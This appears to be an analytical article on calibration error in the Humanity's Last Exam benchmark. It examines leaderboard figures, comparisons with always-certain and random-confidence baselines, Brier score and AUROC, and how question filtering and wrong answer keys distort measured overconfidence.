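| August 2025 | GPT-5 | OpenAI | 25.3% | 75% | 50% |
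| February 2026 | Kimi K2.5 | Moonshot AI | 24.4% | 76% | 67% |
| February 2026 | GPT-5 Pro | OpenAI | 31.6% | 68% | 49% |
| February 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | Anthropic | 34.4% | 66% | 46% |
| May 2026 | Claude Opus 4.7 | Anthropic | 36.2% | 64% | 47% |
| May 2026 | Muse Spark | Meta | 40.6% | 59% | 50% |
| May 2026 | GPT-5.4 Pro | OpenAI | 44.3% | 56% | 38% |
| May 2026 | Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | Google | 46.4% | 54% | 51% |
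| November 2026 | Entry listed first | – | 54.8% | 45% | 39% |
| November 2026 | Entry listed second | – | 46.5% | 54% | 20% |
| November 2026 | Claude Sonnet 5.5 | Anthropic | 46.1% | 54% | not listed |

All of these scores are for the final version of the exam, or for its text-only questions if the model can't read images. Kimi K2.5 was probably also scored on the text-only questions, because its margin of error on the leaderboard, 1.81 points, is consistent with about 2,160 questions. The margin would be about 1.7 points for the full exam's 2,500 questions.

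In the first preprint, which used the original 3,000 questions, Phan and colleagues reported higher calibration errors for the launch models: 92.5% for GPT-4o, 88.9% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 93.4% for o1 and 81.8% for DeepSeek-R1. The later figures are 3.5 to 10.4 points lower, even though the accuracy of all four models also fell slightly, which by itself would have raised the errors.

The January error for o1 is also odd because it was higher than the error of about 91% that a model with 9.1% accuracy would have had if it were 100% sure of every answer. That could happen only if most of o1's right answers had fallen into a few of the bins, so a change in the grading or the calculation seems a likelier explanation. Whatever the cause, anyone who compares a January 2025 error with a recent one will overestimate the improvement.

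The whole leaderboard shows the same broad decline in calibration error as the table. On 7 August 2025, Scale Labs listed 33 models, and 26 of them had calibration errors above 70%. By late November 2026, it had added 24 entries. Of the 22 with a listed calibration error, only one was above 70%. The median error was 77% for the August list and 51% for the additions.

The *Nature* paper's statement that most models had calibration errors above 70% was therefore true of the leaderboard in August 2025, but it was no longer true in November 2026, when 25 of the 53 models had errors that high.

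### Comparison with a model that always says 100%

One way to find out how much of the decline comes from accuracy alone is to compare each model with an imaginary one that gives the same answers but states 100% confidence in all of them. The imaginary model's calibration error over the whole exam is very close to 100 minus its accuracy, because its gap in every bin is 100 minus the accuracy in that bin. The fifth column of the table lists these figures.

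GPT-4o's calibration error was 89%, 8 points lower than the 97% it would have had if it had always claimed to be certain. GPT-5's was 50%, 25 points lower than the corresponding 75%. Of the 39-point drop between the two models, about 23 points come from GPT-5's higher accuracy, which would have lowered the error even if both models had always claimed to be certain. The other 16 come from a change in the confidence levels the models stated.

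Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro had a calibration error of 72%, and its Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview had one of 51%. The error fell by 21 points between the two models, while accuracy rose by 25. The newer model's error is less than 3 points below the 54% it would have had if it had stated 100% confidence in every answer. That gap is the smallest among the 53 entries with a calibration error in November 2026.

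The figures for OpenAI's models suggest that HLE's scoring script skips the last bin. If it does, an always-certain model with Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview's accuracy would also get a slightly lower score, between 51% and 53%, which leaves little or no difference between the two.

Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview's calibration error most likely arises because the model states close to 100% confidence for nearly every answer, though the error alone doesn't prove this. A model with the same accuracy would have an error of about 50% if it stated 0% confidence for half of its answers and 100% for the rest, regardless of which were right. That would be strange behaviour, and anyone with the stated confidences could rule it out.

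A model can have a higher calibration error than it would by always saying 100%. If it got half of its answers right, but gave 0% confidence for the right ones and 100% for the wrong ones, its calibration error would be 100%, twice that of an always-certain model with the same accuracy. An error well below the figure in the fifth column shows that a model isn't simply claiming certainty everywhere, but not that it is less confident when it is wrong. For example, o3's error was only 2 points lower than it would have been with random percentages.

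The comparison will become more important as accuracy rises. In *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (November 2026), Anthropic reported that Claude Fable 5.2 answered 74.2% of HLE's questions correctly with tools. At that accuracy, a model that stated 100% confidence in every answer would have a calibration error of only 26%, lower than all but one of the errors in the table.

The *Nature* paper lists later models separately because their developers had access to the public questions. If a model saw some of the answers in training, its accuracy on HLE will overstate its ability, and its calibration error will be lower without any change in how it judges its own answers. Scores on the private questions could reveal this, but Scale Labs doesn't publish them.

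### Models with the same accuracy

Calibration error does not depend only on accuracy, and models with nearly equal accuracy can have very different calibration errors. For example, near the top of the November 2026 leaderboard, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview has 46.44% accuracy and a calibration error of 51%, while the entry just above it has 46.50% accuracy and a calibration error of 20%. With 2,500 questions, the difference in accuracy is one or two answers.

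Because of the lower limit on the calibration error, a model's average confidence can't be higher than its accuracy plus its calibration error. For the 20% entry, that sum is about 67%, but if the script skips a bin, the true average could be a few points higher, so 70% is a safer limit. For Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, the same sum is 97%.

There is some reason to treat the 20% entry with care. Its listed accuracy is 46.50%, but each of HLE's 2,500 questions is worth 0.04 percentage points, so the nearest possible scores are 46.48% and 46.52%. Its margin of error, 2.00 points, is also slightly larger than those of entries with similar accuracy. The simplest explanation is that someone rounded both numbers to one decimal place before adding them to the leaderboard, but the model may instead have answered only about 2,390 of the questions.

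Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview's first score had the same peculiarity. The February copy listed 45.90% accuracy and a calibration error of 50%, which had changed to 46.44% and 51% by May. The board has also contained at least one clear mistake. In August 2025, Scale Labs listed an entry with 7.24% accuracy and gave 76.00 points as both its margin of error and its calibration error. A revised run or a mistyped number might turn a calibration error of 50% into one of 20%, but rounding couldn't, and it would be useful to see this result repeated.

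The contrast doesn't depend on that entry alone, however:

| Accuracy | Calibration errors of entries near that accuracy |
|---|---|
| 44–45% | 38% (GPT-5.4 Pro), 51% |
| 36–38% | 42%, 47% (Claude Opus 4.7), 57% |
| 24–26% | 50% (GPT-5), 55%, 67% (Kimi K2.5) |
| 20–22% | 34% (o3), 72% (Gemini 2.5 Pro) |
| 17–19% | 44%, 57% (o4-mini), 70%, 71% |

The largest of these gaps, 38 points, is between o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Both models got about four questions in five wrong. o3's average confidence was 55%. By the same calculation as before, Gemini 2.5 Pro's can't have been much above 94% and was probably not far below it.

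Calibration errors on the leaderboard vary most among entries with between 10% and 30% accuracy, where they range from 34% to 82%. The 22 entries with less than 10% accuracy all have errors of at least 69%. Those with more than 30% accuracy all have errors of 57% or less, partly because even a model that always reported 100% confidence would have an error below 70% at that accuracy.

Scale Labs gives a margin of error for accuracy, about 2 points either way for the leading models, but none for calibration error. For a very overconfident model, calibration error is not much more than average confidence minus accuracy, so the calibration error is uncertain by at least a similar amount. The calibration errors of Claude Opus 4.6 (46%) and Claude Opus 4.7 (47%) are therefore too close to rank one model above the other.

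### An uneven decline

Higher accuracy lowers calibration error even for a model that is always certain, so a fairer way to track a developer's progress is to divide each model's calibration error by the error it would have had if it had always stated 100% confidence. A result near 100% means the model did little better than if it had claimed certainty throughout. Dividing also works better than subtracting one error from the other, because the largest possible difference shrinks as accuracy rises.

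| Developer | Calibration error as a share of the always-certain error, in order of release |
|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-4o 91%, o1 90%, o3 43%, GPT-5 67%, GPT-5 Pro 72%, GPT-5.4 Pro 68% |
| Anthropic | Claude 3.5 Sonnet 88%, Sonnet 4 81%, Opus 4.1 80%, Opus 4.6 70%, Opus 4.7 74% |
| Google | Gemini 1.5 Pro 92%, Gemini 2.5 Pro 92%, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview 95% |
| Meta | Llama 4 Maverick 88%, Muse Spark 84% |
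| Moonshot AI | Kimi K2 86%, Kimi K2.5 89% |
| DeepSeek | R1 80%, R1 (May 2025 update) 91% |

OpenAI's calibration improved in one jump with o3, which had an error of 34% in April 2025, but later models lost part of that gain. GPT-5, four months later, was more accurate, but its error was higher, at 50%. By May 2026, GPT-5.4 Pro was more than twice as accurate as o3, but its error of 38% was still 4 points higher than o3's. Relative to the always-certain model, its calibration was about the same as GPT-5's.

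Calibration on HLE can differ as much among one developer's models as between developers, so it is better thought of as a property of a particular model than of a company. In August 2025, OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, a model that anyone can download, had a calibration error of 76% on the text-only questions, with 15.5% accuracy. Its calibration error was 90% of its rate of wrong answers, about the same as for o1, compared with 67% for GPT-5 at the time.

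Anthropic's decline was more gradual. Calibration error fell 37 points, from 84% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 47% for Claude Opus 4.7, while accuracy rose 32 points. The rise in accuracy alone would have produced most of that fall, but calibration error also dropped as a share of the wrong-answer rate, from 88% to 74%. The last step was a slight rise, too small to mean much.

DeepSeek's models show that the error can rise along with accuracy. The original R1 had 8.5% accuracy and a 73% error, the lowest error of the launch models. The updated version from May 2025 had 14.0% accuracy and a 78% error, according to the text-only results in the February 2026 copy. Its confidence rose by more than its accuracy did. Kimi K2 and K2.5 showed a milder version of this pattern. Accuracy rose from 4.7% to 24.4%, while the error fell by 15 points, from 82% to 67%. In a model that was always certain, the same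 gain in accuracy would have lowered the error by about 20 points.

These sequences mix standard models with more expensive ones and different amounts of reasoning before each answer, so they aren't controlled comparisons. It's also impossible to tell from the scores what the developers changed. Still, higher accuracy didn't automatically bring better calibration. The accuracy of Google's models rose tenfold between Gemini 1.5 Pro and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, but they stayed about as close to reporting full confidence in every answer as at the start.

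### Missing figures

Two of the 55 entries on the November 2026 leaderboard have no reported calibration error. One has 30.12% accuracy. The other is Claude Sonnet 5.5, marked as new, with 46.12% accuracy, which is level with Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview and the entry with the 20% calibration error. Its own calibration error could therefore plausibly be anywhere in a range of 30 points or more.

The exam's early leaderboard also omitted calibration error. Scale Labs' *Humanity's Last Exam (Preview)*, which covers a 2,700-question version, describes calibration error as an important metric but reports only accuracy, with a top score of 18.81%.

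The benchmarking company Artificial Analysis independently tests newer models on 2,158 text-only questions from HLE, but it doesn't report calibration errors. In August 2026, its *Humanity's Last Exam Benchmark Leaderboard* put Claude Fable 5 first with 55.5%, just ahead of Claude Opus 5 with 54.9%. Its scores can't be matched with entries on Scale's board because Artificial Analysis uses a subset of the questions and grades the answers separately. The leaderboard also reports how much text each model produces, what it costs and how long it takes.

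Developers' announcements are no substitute because they tend to give only accuracy, often measured under different conditions. Claude Fable 5.2, for instance, scored 74.2% with tools, whereas a model taking HLE in the standard way answers from what it has learned. Even if Anthropic had published a calibration error with that score, a comparison with the errors above would require a run without tools.

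Newer versions of the exam may make it harder to continue the record of calibration errors. CAIS and Scale AI launched HLE-Diamond, a refined set of 1,000 questions, in September 2026. Scale Labs' overview page shows the top three accuracies on it, 60.6%, 55.0% and 53.2% (the last for Google's Gemini 4 Argon), but no calibration errors. The page also omits them for the company's other tests. With bins of 100, a calibration error on HLE-Diamond would be calculated from only ten bins, and a script that skipped the last one would leave out a tenth of the answers.

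The leaderboard doesn't list each model's average stated confidence, though the evaluators could easily publish it. They already have the stated confidence for every question, because they need it to compute the calibration error. The average would show directly whether Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview's confidence is near 100% on every question, and whether the confidence of the entry with the 20% error is lower overall or merely less consistent.

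## Whether a lower calibration error means a model knows when it is wrong

A model can lower its calibration error on HLE just by becoming less confident about everything. When most of its answers are wrong, almost any drop in its stated confidence brings that confidence closer to its accuracy, even if the drop applies to right and wrong answers alike. Han and colleagues tested whether this explained o3's unusually low calibration error.

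### o3 compared with random numbers

The researchers thought the even spread of o3's percentages was a good sign, but not proof that the percentages were informative. To test this, they compared each model's calibration error with the error it got from random percentages.

| Model | Average confidence | Error with its own percentages | Error with random percentages |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 55% | 34% | 36% |
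| o4-mini | 77% | 57% | 39% |
| o3-mini (text-only questions) | 96% | 80% | 42% |
| o1 | 93% | 83% | 45% |

Some researchers argued that a model should at least beat random numbers before anyone calls it well calibrated. Three of the four models did far worse than random numbers. o3 did 2 points better, a difference they judged too small to matter.

They also drew a calibration curve, which sorts answers into ten groups by stated confidence and plots each group's accuracy. For a well-calibrated model, accuracy rises from about 5% in the lowest group to about 95% in the highest. For o3, they saw "no strong visual correlation" between confidence and accuracy. If o3's answers were spread evenly, each group held about 250, which gives a margin of error of about 5 points either way. A steep rise would have been clear on the chart, but a gentle one, say from 10% to 30%, would have been easier to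 miss.

The comparison with random numbers is slightly unfair to o3, because they average 50% and o3's percentages averaged 55%. Only a fifth of o3's answers were right, so that difference alone adds a few points to its calibration error. A fairer test would shuffle o3's own percentages among its answers, which keeps their average and spread but breaks their link with the answers. If the spread was as even as Han and colleagues describe, the shuffled percentages should have a calibration error of about 45% over all bins, or about 40% if the scoring script skips the last bin. o3's error was 34%, which hints at a stronger link between confidence and accuracy than the chart showed, but the estimate depends on how even the spread was.

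### Why random numbers do so well

Consider a model that gets 20% of its answers right and chooses its percentages without any regard to the questions. Apart from chance, its calibration error depends only on which percentages it uses:

| Stated confidence | Calibration error |
|---|---|
| 100% every time | 80% |
| Random, spread evenly from 0% to 100% | 42% |
| 50% every time | 30% |
| 20% every time | 0% |

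Replacing constant certainty with random confidence values nearly halves the calibration error, entirely because average confidence falls. Cutting the average from 100% to 50% shrinks the gap with accuracy from 80 points to 30. The spread of the random values then adds 12 points back, because some of them are far too high. If o3 had stated 50% confidence in every answer, its calibration error would have been about 30%, lower than its actual 34%.

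Random confidence scores give a lower calibration error than constant certainty only on hard tests, where a model gets less than two thirds of its answers right. On GSM8K, an easy arithmetic test, o3's lower confidence raised its calibration error.

The same comparison for newer models requires only their accuracy. The accuracies and calibration errors below come from Scale Labs' leaderboard. The other two columns are calculated for all bins, without the small addition for chance.

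| Model | Accuracy | Random percentages | 50% every time | Actual error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 25.3% | 38% | 25% | 50% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 36.2% | 32% | 14% | 47% |
| Muse Spark | 40.6% | 30% | 9% | 50% |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | 44.3% | 29% | 6% | 38% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 46.4% | 29% | 4% | 51% |
| Entry listed second, November 2026 | 46.5% | 29% | 4% | 20% |
| Entry listed first, November 2026 | 54.8% | 29% | 5% | 39% |

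Only the entry with the 20% error has a lower error than random numbers would give. *HLE-Verified* also reports errors for seven models from late 2025 and early 2026 on the original text-only questions, and all seven do worse than random numbers would. Claude Opus 4.6 comes closest, with an error of 40% compared with the 31% expected from random numbers.

A model that fails the test is overconfident on average, but its percentages may still be informative. Model D from the first section, for example, scores 30 points worse than random numbers even though its inflated percentages are well ordered. Passing proves little too, since a model that writes 50% every time passes easily, and its score becomes nearly perfect as its accuracy approaches 50%.

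### A model that always writes 25%

A model with Model B's weakness could get a quarter of HLE's questions right and state 25% confidence in every answer. Its confidence would not distinguish any of its 1,875 wrong answers from the right ones. *Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models* shows that such a model's RMS calibration error is exactly zero when all the answers fall into one bin. With HLE's smaller bins, it would be about 4%.

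The paper adds that calibration depends on both the model and the set of questions. Suppose the same model gets 35% of the mathematics questions right and 18% of the rest. Its stated confidence of 25% is then 10 points too low for mathematics and 7 points too high for everything else, but the two errors cancel out in the overall average. The model's near-perfect score therefore describes neither kind of question, and would mislead a biologist who relied on it.

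A model can have a low calibration error and still barely separate its right answers from its wrong ones, even if it doesn't state exactly the same confidence every time. *Bigger or Cheaper?* (2026) tested models that answer questions about images, using the expected calibration error (ECE), which averages the gaps between confidence and accuracy without squaring them. One model's stated confidence stayed near 90% on images where it was right about 90% of the time. Its ECE was only 0.011, but its AUROC was 0.56, barely above chance. A signal taken from inside the same model had a higher ECE, 0.053, but an AUROC of 0.95 on the same answers, so choosing the signal with the lower ECE would have meant choosing the one that was much worse at separating right answers from wrong ones.

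### What the Brier score and AUROC add

The Brier score compares confidence with the result one answer at a time, so it needs no bins. It is the average squared difference between the stated confidence and the outcome, where a right answer counts as 1 and a wrong one as 0. Lower is better. Here it is for five answers:

| Stated confidence | Result | Squared difference |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | Right | 0.01 |
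| 80% | Wrong | 0.64 |
| 60% | Right | 0.16 |
| 30% | Wrong | 0.09 |
| 10% | Wrong | 0.01 |

The differences add up to 0.91, so the Brier score is 0.91 / 5, or 0.18. More than two thirds of it comes from the one confident mistake.

AUROC compares the confidence of each right answer with that of each wrong one. Two right answers and three wrong ones make six pairs. The right answer has the higher confidence in all but one, where the right answer is at 60% and the wrong one at 80%, so the AUROC is 5/6, or 0.83.

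Suppose the model had given all five answers a confidence of 40%, its actual accuracy. With them all in one bin, its calibration error would improve from 14% to zero. But its Brier score would worsen to 0.24, and its AUROC would fall to 0.5 because every pair would be tied.

The reason for the disagreement is visible in a formula that *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* credits to Murphy (1973). If a is overall accuracy, wₖ is a bin's share of the answers, and all the answers in a bin have the same confidence, then

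Brier score = Σ wₖ(confₖ − accₖ)² − Σ wₖ(accₖ − a)² + a(1 − a)

The first term, reliability, is the square of HLE's calibration error. The second, resolution, measures how far the accuracy in each bin departs from overall accuracy. It is large when a model's confidence separates groups of answers with high accuracy from groups with low accuracy. The last term depends only on how many answers are right. HLE's calibration error does not include resolution.

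The four hypothetical models from the first section, all with 20% accuracy, show what each measure picks up:

| Model | Stated confidence | Calibration error | Resolution | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90% always | 70% | 0 | 0.65 | 0.5 |
| B | 20% always | 0% | 0 | 0.16 | 0.5 |
| C | 80% or 5% | 0% | 0.09 | 0.07 | 0.875 |
| D | 95% or 85% | 72% | 0.09 | 0.59 | 0.875 |

Calibration error doesn't distinguish B from C. It also ranks D slightly below A, even though only D's percentages carry information. The Brier score distinguishes B from C but gives D little credit because its percentages are heavily inflated. AUROC gives D full credit because the inflation doesn't affect it.

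*Reasoning Models Better Express Their Confidence* (2025) found a few cases where non-reasoning models had higher AUROCs than reasoning models but worse Brier scores. The non-reasoning models used only two levels of confidence, which was enough to rank their answers but not to give accurate probabilities.

The Brier score also has a weakness on a test like HLE. A model that gets 8% of its answers right can score 0.07, as good as Model C, by always giving 8% as its confidence, which does nothing to distinguish its right answers from its wrong ones. A fairer test is to compare each model's Brier score with a(1 − a), the score it would get by always giving its own accuracy, a, as its confidence. If a model scores below this, its confidence carries some information about individual answers.

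Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview stays close to constant certainty on HLE, but on another test its stated confidence was clearly better than a constant figure. *Confidence Bench* (ffrench-Constant, Yang and colleagues, 2026) gave 15 models 200 private multiple-choice questions. A quarter of them asked for details that only someone who had seen a particular object or event would know, such as the colour of a certain kiosk in Madrid on a certain day. Gemini was right 82.7% of the time and had a Brier score of 0.103, better than the 0.143 it would have got by stating 82.7% confidence every time. This may be partly because a model can easily recognise that it has to guess on those questions, and the prompt gave 25% as the right confidence for a guess. Guesses are harder to recognise on HLE, because an expert could work out the answer to every question.

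### How well confidence separates right from wrong answers on HLE

Published AUROCs for HLE are scarce. The clearest comes from *Agentic Confidence Calibration* (Zhang, Xiong and Wu, 2026), which tested agents, models that can search the web and execute code, on 500 HLE questions. The agents used models such as GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, which are well behind those of late 2026. The agents' stated confidence on these questions had an ECE of 0.656, a Brier score of 0.531 and an AUROC of 0.614.

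An AUROC of this size is consistent with the flat-looking curve that Han and colleagues drew for o3. If a model's confidence were spread evenly across the scale and its accuracy rose gradually from 10% at the bottom to 30% at the top, its overall accuracy would be 20% and its AUROC would be about 0.60.

The same experiment included easier questions, and there the two measures came apart:

| Questions | ECE | AUROC |
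|---|---|---|
| Simple factual questions | 0.121 | 0.655 |
| GPQA, graduate-level science | 0.454 | 0.593 |
| HLE | 0.656 | 0.614 |

The calibration error was more than five times as large on HLE as on the easiest set, while discrimination hardly changed. The agents were slightly better than chance at spotting their mistakes on all three sets. Much of the error on HLE therefore seems to reflect how hard the questions are, and a model could halve that error without getting better at spotting its mistakes.

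Zhang, Xiong and Wu did far more than halve it. They trained a small statistical model on graded answers to produce a new confidence score from the agents' internal probabilities. The ECE on HLE fell to 0.031, close to perfect, while the AUROC only rose to 0.644. The new Brier score was 0.090. The results fit an accuracy of about 10%, and a model that accurate would also score 0.09 by writing 10% beside every answer. (*Annotation-Efficient Universal Honesty Alignment* describes a similar effect on other tests, where the 2025 paper found that lowering confidence on all questions reduced ECE but left AUROC unsatisfactory.)

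For newer models, the available AUROCs come from easier tests than HLE. *The Metacognitive Profile Atlas* (2026) measured stated confidence in 33 models on up to 1,500 questions from MMLU, an undergraduate-level test. Claude Opus 4.6 had the highest AUROC, 0.806, and Gemini 3.1 Pro had 0.765. *Screen Before You Interpret* (2026) reports that the 33 models averaged 0.697 and that the median model stated at least 90% confidence on 91% of the questions. So a model can state high confidence on nearly every question and still tend to give higher percentages to its right answers than to its wrong ones, as Model D does. Gemini 3.1 Pro's poor calibration error on HLE doesn't show whether it does the same there.

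Even these better AUROCs leave a user with many mistakes. In *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward*, Yona, Geva and Matias (2026) simulated a well-calibrated model that gets 25% of its answers wrong and has an AUROC of 0.71. To cut its error rate to 5% by withholding its least confident answers, the model would also have to withhold 52% of its correct ones. That loss would still be about 28% at an AUROC of 0.85, and would become negligible only at 0.95 or more. They suspect that this limit is fundamental, because the model itself may often lack the information needed to tell a true answer from a false one. Similarly, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) write in *Confidence Comes from Experience* that research on models' internal workings suggests stated confidence tracks a model's commitment to its answer more than whether the answer is right.

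### The case for lower confidence anyway

Han and colleagues did not conclude that the percentages were worthless. All four models were less confident on HLE than on GSM8K:

| Model | Accuracy, GSM8K → HLE | Average confidence, GSM8K → HLE |
|---|---|---|
| o3 | 97% → 20% | 84% → 55% |
| o4-mini | 97% → 18% | 99% → 77% |
| o3-mini | 96% → 13% | 100% → 96% |
| o1 | 96% → 8% | 100% → 93% |

The models' confidence evidently reflected, to some degree, that the HLE questions were harder. HLE can't measure this kind of discrimination because all of its questions are hard, but most users ask a mixture of easy and hard questions. Suppose someone asks o4-mini 1,000 questions from each test, and it gives 99% confidence for every GSM8K answer and 77% for every HLE answer. Within each test, its confidence would not distinguish right answers from wrong ones, but its AUROC over the mixture would be 0.90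 because most of the wrong answers are among those marked 77%.

However, the models' confidence fell much too little to match the drop in their accuracy. Between the two tests, o4-mini's accuracy fell by 79 points and its confidence by 22. o1's confidence fell by only 7 points, and a user who saw 93% beside an answer would have had little reason to suspect that o1 got 92% of such questions wrong.

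Lower confidence on hard questions can also help a user who has no way of telling the right answers from the wrong ones. Suppose checking an answer costs $10 and relying on a wrong one costs $40. Someone who takes the percentages at face value should then check every answer marked below 75%. With 100 answers from each of the four hypothetical models, the costs are:

| Model | What the user does | Cost |
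|---|---|---|
| A (90% always) | Relies on all 100, of which 80 are wrong | $3,200 |
| B (20% always) | Checks all 100 | $1,000 |
| C (80% or 5%) | Relies on 20, of which 4 are wrong, and checks 80 | $960 |
| D (95% or 85%) | Relies on all 100, of which 80 are wrong | $3,200 |

Going from A to B saves $2,200, even though B has no discrimination, and going from B to C saves another $40. When a model is wrong four times out of five, nearly all the benefit comes from warning the user not to trust it. A fall in calibration error like o3's could therefore be useful even if o3's confidence percentages were no better than chance for identifying its mistakes.

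Discrimination becomes more valuable to this user as models improve. If half of the 100 answers are right and the model assigns 50% confidence to each, the user still checks them all and pays $1,000. If it accurately assigns 90% to one half and 10% to the other, the user checks only the 10% half and pays $700. At the accuracy leading models reached on HLE in 2026, discrimination is worth several times as much to this user as it was when o3 came out.

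## How question selection and wrong answer keys affect the calibration error

Humanity's Last Exam selected questions that leading models had answered wrongly. On such questions, a model can look overconfident even if its stated confidence is accurate in general. Some of the answer keys are also wrong, so some correct answers are marked as mistakes. The effect of selection was largest for the models tested at launch, while the effect of wrong keys grows as models improve.

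### The difficulty filter

The organisers tried each proposed question on GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1. If it had no image, they also tried it on o1-mini and o1-preview, which could read only text. Phan and colleagues explain that an exact-match question could go forward only if every one of these models failed it. The rule for multiple-choice questions was looser because a model can guess the right option. A question could go forward if the models as a group did no better than chance. With six models and five options, chance would produce 1.2 right answers on average, so a question could still go forward if one model answered it correctly.

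Contributors made more than 70,000 attempts, and about 13,000 passed. Reviewers and organisers narrowed these down to about 6,000 candidates and chose the final questions from them. According to the *Nature* paper *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities*, they also encouraged contributors to alter a question, for example by changing the number of answer choices, if a model had reached the right answer by faulty reasoning.

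Choosing questions by whether a model answered them correctly distorts its measured calibration. Suppose a model states 60% confidence in each of its answers to 1,000 questions and gets 600 right, so it is perfectly calibrated. Someone then builds an exam from the 400 questions it missed. The model gives the same answers with the same 60% confidence, but its accuracy on this exam is 0% and its calibration error is 60%.

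This example assumes that the model repeats its mistakes. If it instead had a 60% chance of getting each question right on every new try, it would get about 240 of the 400 right the second time, and the apparent overconfidence would vanish. The launch models mostly repeated their failures, with GPT-4o getting 2.7% of the final questions right and o1 getting 8.0%. The *Nature* paper attributes such scores to random variation and lucky guesses, and warns that small gains near zero are weak evidence of progress. It also acknowledges that the low scores are partly by design.

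But the filter probably doesn't account for all of the launch models' overconfidence. About 19% of the attempts passed the filter, so o1 must have failed at least roughly that share (slightly less if it was often the one model that guessed a multiple-choice question correctly). Its average confidence on the final exam was 93%. If it was just as confident about everything that contributors tried, it would have been calibrated with a failure rate of about 7%, so it was at least around 10 points too confident before the filter removed anything. The gap could be much larger, because o1 may have failed many questions that another model got right. Its results on all 70,000 attempts would show the actual size.

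### Models that took no part in the filter

Most models on the leaderboard were not used to filter the questions. The filter can still make them look overconfident, depending on how often they get the same questions right and wrong as the older models that were used.

Suppose a new model states 60% confidence on each of 1,000 questions and gets 600 right. An older model gets 500 of the same questions right, and the exam keeps only the 500 that the older model missed.

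| Questions both models get right | New model's right answers on the exam | New model's accuracy | Apparent overconfidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 (no relation between them) | 300 of 500 | 60% | 0 points |
| 400 | 200 of 500 | 40% | 20 points |
| 500 (everything the older model solves) | 100 of 500 | 20% | 40 points |

DeepSeek-R1 is an early example of a model that wasn't used to filter the questions. It got 8.5% of the text-only questions right, hardly more than o1's 8.0% on the whole exam. Since the difference is so small, DeepSeek-R1 probably found the same questions difficult, and the filter may have affected its score almost as much as o1's.

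The effect should shrink as newer models improve on the ones used to filter the questions. If the older model had solved only 50 of the 1,000 questions, and the new model had also solved those 50, the new model would get 550 of the remaining 950 right, or 58%. Its stated 60% would be only 2 points too high. Leading models of 2026 are probably closer to this case on questions they find difficult, because GPT-4o would have gotten most of those wrong.

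The filter also can't explain most of the calibration error of a model that states close to 100% confidence on nearly every question, as Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview appears to do on HLE. If it had stated 95% on all 70,000 attempts and been perfectly calibrated, it would have missed 3,500. Even if all 3,500 were among the 13,000 that passed the filter, it would have got 73% of those 13,000 right. It actually got 46% of the final questions right. Unless the human reviewers happened to favour the questions it misses, or many of the answer keys are wrong, its overconfidence is much greater than the filter could produce.

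The standard prompt doesn't mention the filter, so the only evidence that a question is unusually hard is the question itself. A developer could train a model on similar questions until it stated low confidence on anything that resembled HLE. This would lower its calibration error on the exam, but the model might then be underconfident on questions that only look difficult.

### Why wrong keys pass the filter

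If a contributor enters the wrong answer as the key, every model that answers correctly appears to fail, so even an easy question can pass the filter.

Suppose 3% of the 70,000 attempts, or 2,100, had wrong keys, and the models appeared to fail all of them. Those 2,100 would make up 16% of the 13,000 attempts that passed. A small error rate among attempts can therefore become a large one in the exam unless human reviewers catch the mistakes.

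The reviewers had graduate degrees in their fields, but they did not have to fully verify a solution if that would take more than five minutes. Their main task was to judge whether each question met the guidelines. Phan and colleagues cite this limit as the reason for asking the public to report errors after the launch.

### How often experts dispute the answers

The organisers also audited the questions by recruiting students from leading American universities to solve a sample of 200 in full. The auditors, the organisers and the question's author reviewed any disputed answer until they agreed. This first round revealed some common problems, such as answers that depended on rounded numbers. The organisers removed or revised similar questions throughout the exam, then audited a new sample of 200. From this work they estimated an expert disagreement rate of 15.4% for the public questions.

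With a sample of 200, that estimate has a margin of error of about 5 points. It also measures disagreement, which isn't quite the same as the share of wrong keys, because an auditor can be mistaken or can agree with the question's author on a wrong answer.

FutureHouse, an organisation that builds AI agents for scientific research, published a higher estimate in July 2025. It checked the biology and chemistry answers against published research, using human review and AI analysis, and concluded that about 30% were probably wrong. The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong* gives the more exact figure, which includes misleading answers as well as incorrect ones. FutureHouse released a smaller set of vetted questions called HLE Bio/Chem Gold.

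In response, Phan and colleagues had several experts review each question in a biology, chemistry and health subset, and they report a disagreement rate of about 18%. The rate would have been 25%, close to FutureHouse's figure, if they had counted every question on which a single expert dissented. They argue that one reviewer is often not enough, because another may know of a decades-old paper that supports the answer. They add that some answers come from contributors' own research experience and may not appear in the literature, and that some multiple-choice questions ask only for the most plausible option.

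These points are reasonable, and they explain much of the gap between 18% and 29%. But under the original call for questions, contributors were supposed to give answers that other experts in the field would accept. If at least one expert objected to a quarter of the questions in this subset, many of them were less clear-cut than the benchmark's makers intended. Even the 18% figure is large enough to matter for calibration, because a model that disagrees with a disputed key may have good reason to be confident.

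### What a wrong key does to the calibration error

A model that gets 950 of 1,000 questions right and states 95% confidence in every answer is perfectly calibrated. If 15.4% of the answer keys are wrong and the errors are spread evenly across the questions, about 146 of the model's right answers will conflict with the key, and the judge will mark only 804 correct. Measured accuracy is then about 80%, and the model appears to be 15 points overconfident.

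The judge would mark 196 of this model's answers wrong, but 146 of them, about three quarters, would be right, so most of the 196 would not be examples of confident error.

More generally, if a is the model's true accuracy and e is the share of wrong keys, recorded accuracy is a(1 − e), and the wrong keys add ae to the gap between confidence and accuracy. (This ignores the occasional wrong answer that happens to match a wrong key.) The damage therefore grows with accuracy:

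| True accuracy | Stated confidence | Recorded accuracy | True gap | Measured gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8% | 93% | 7% | 85 points | 86 points |
| 50% | 50% | 42% | 0 points | 8 points |
| 95% | 95% | 80% | 0 points | 15 points |

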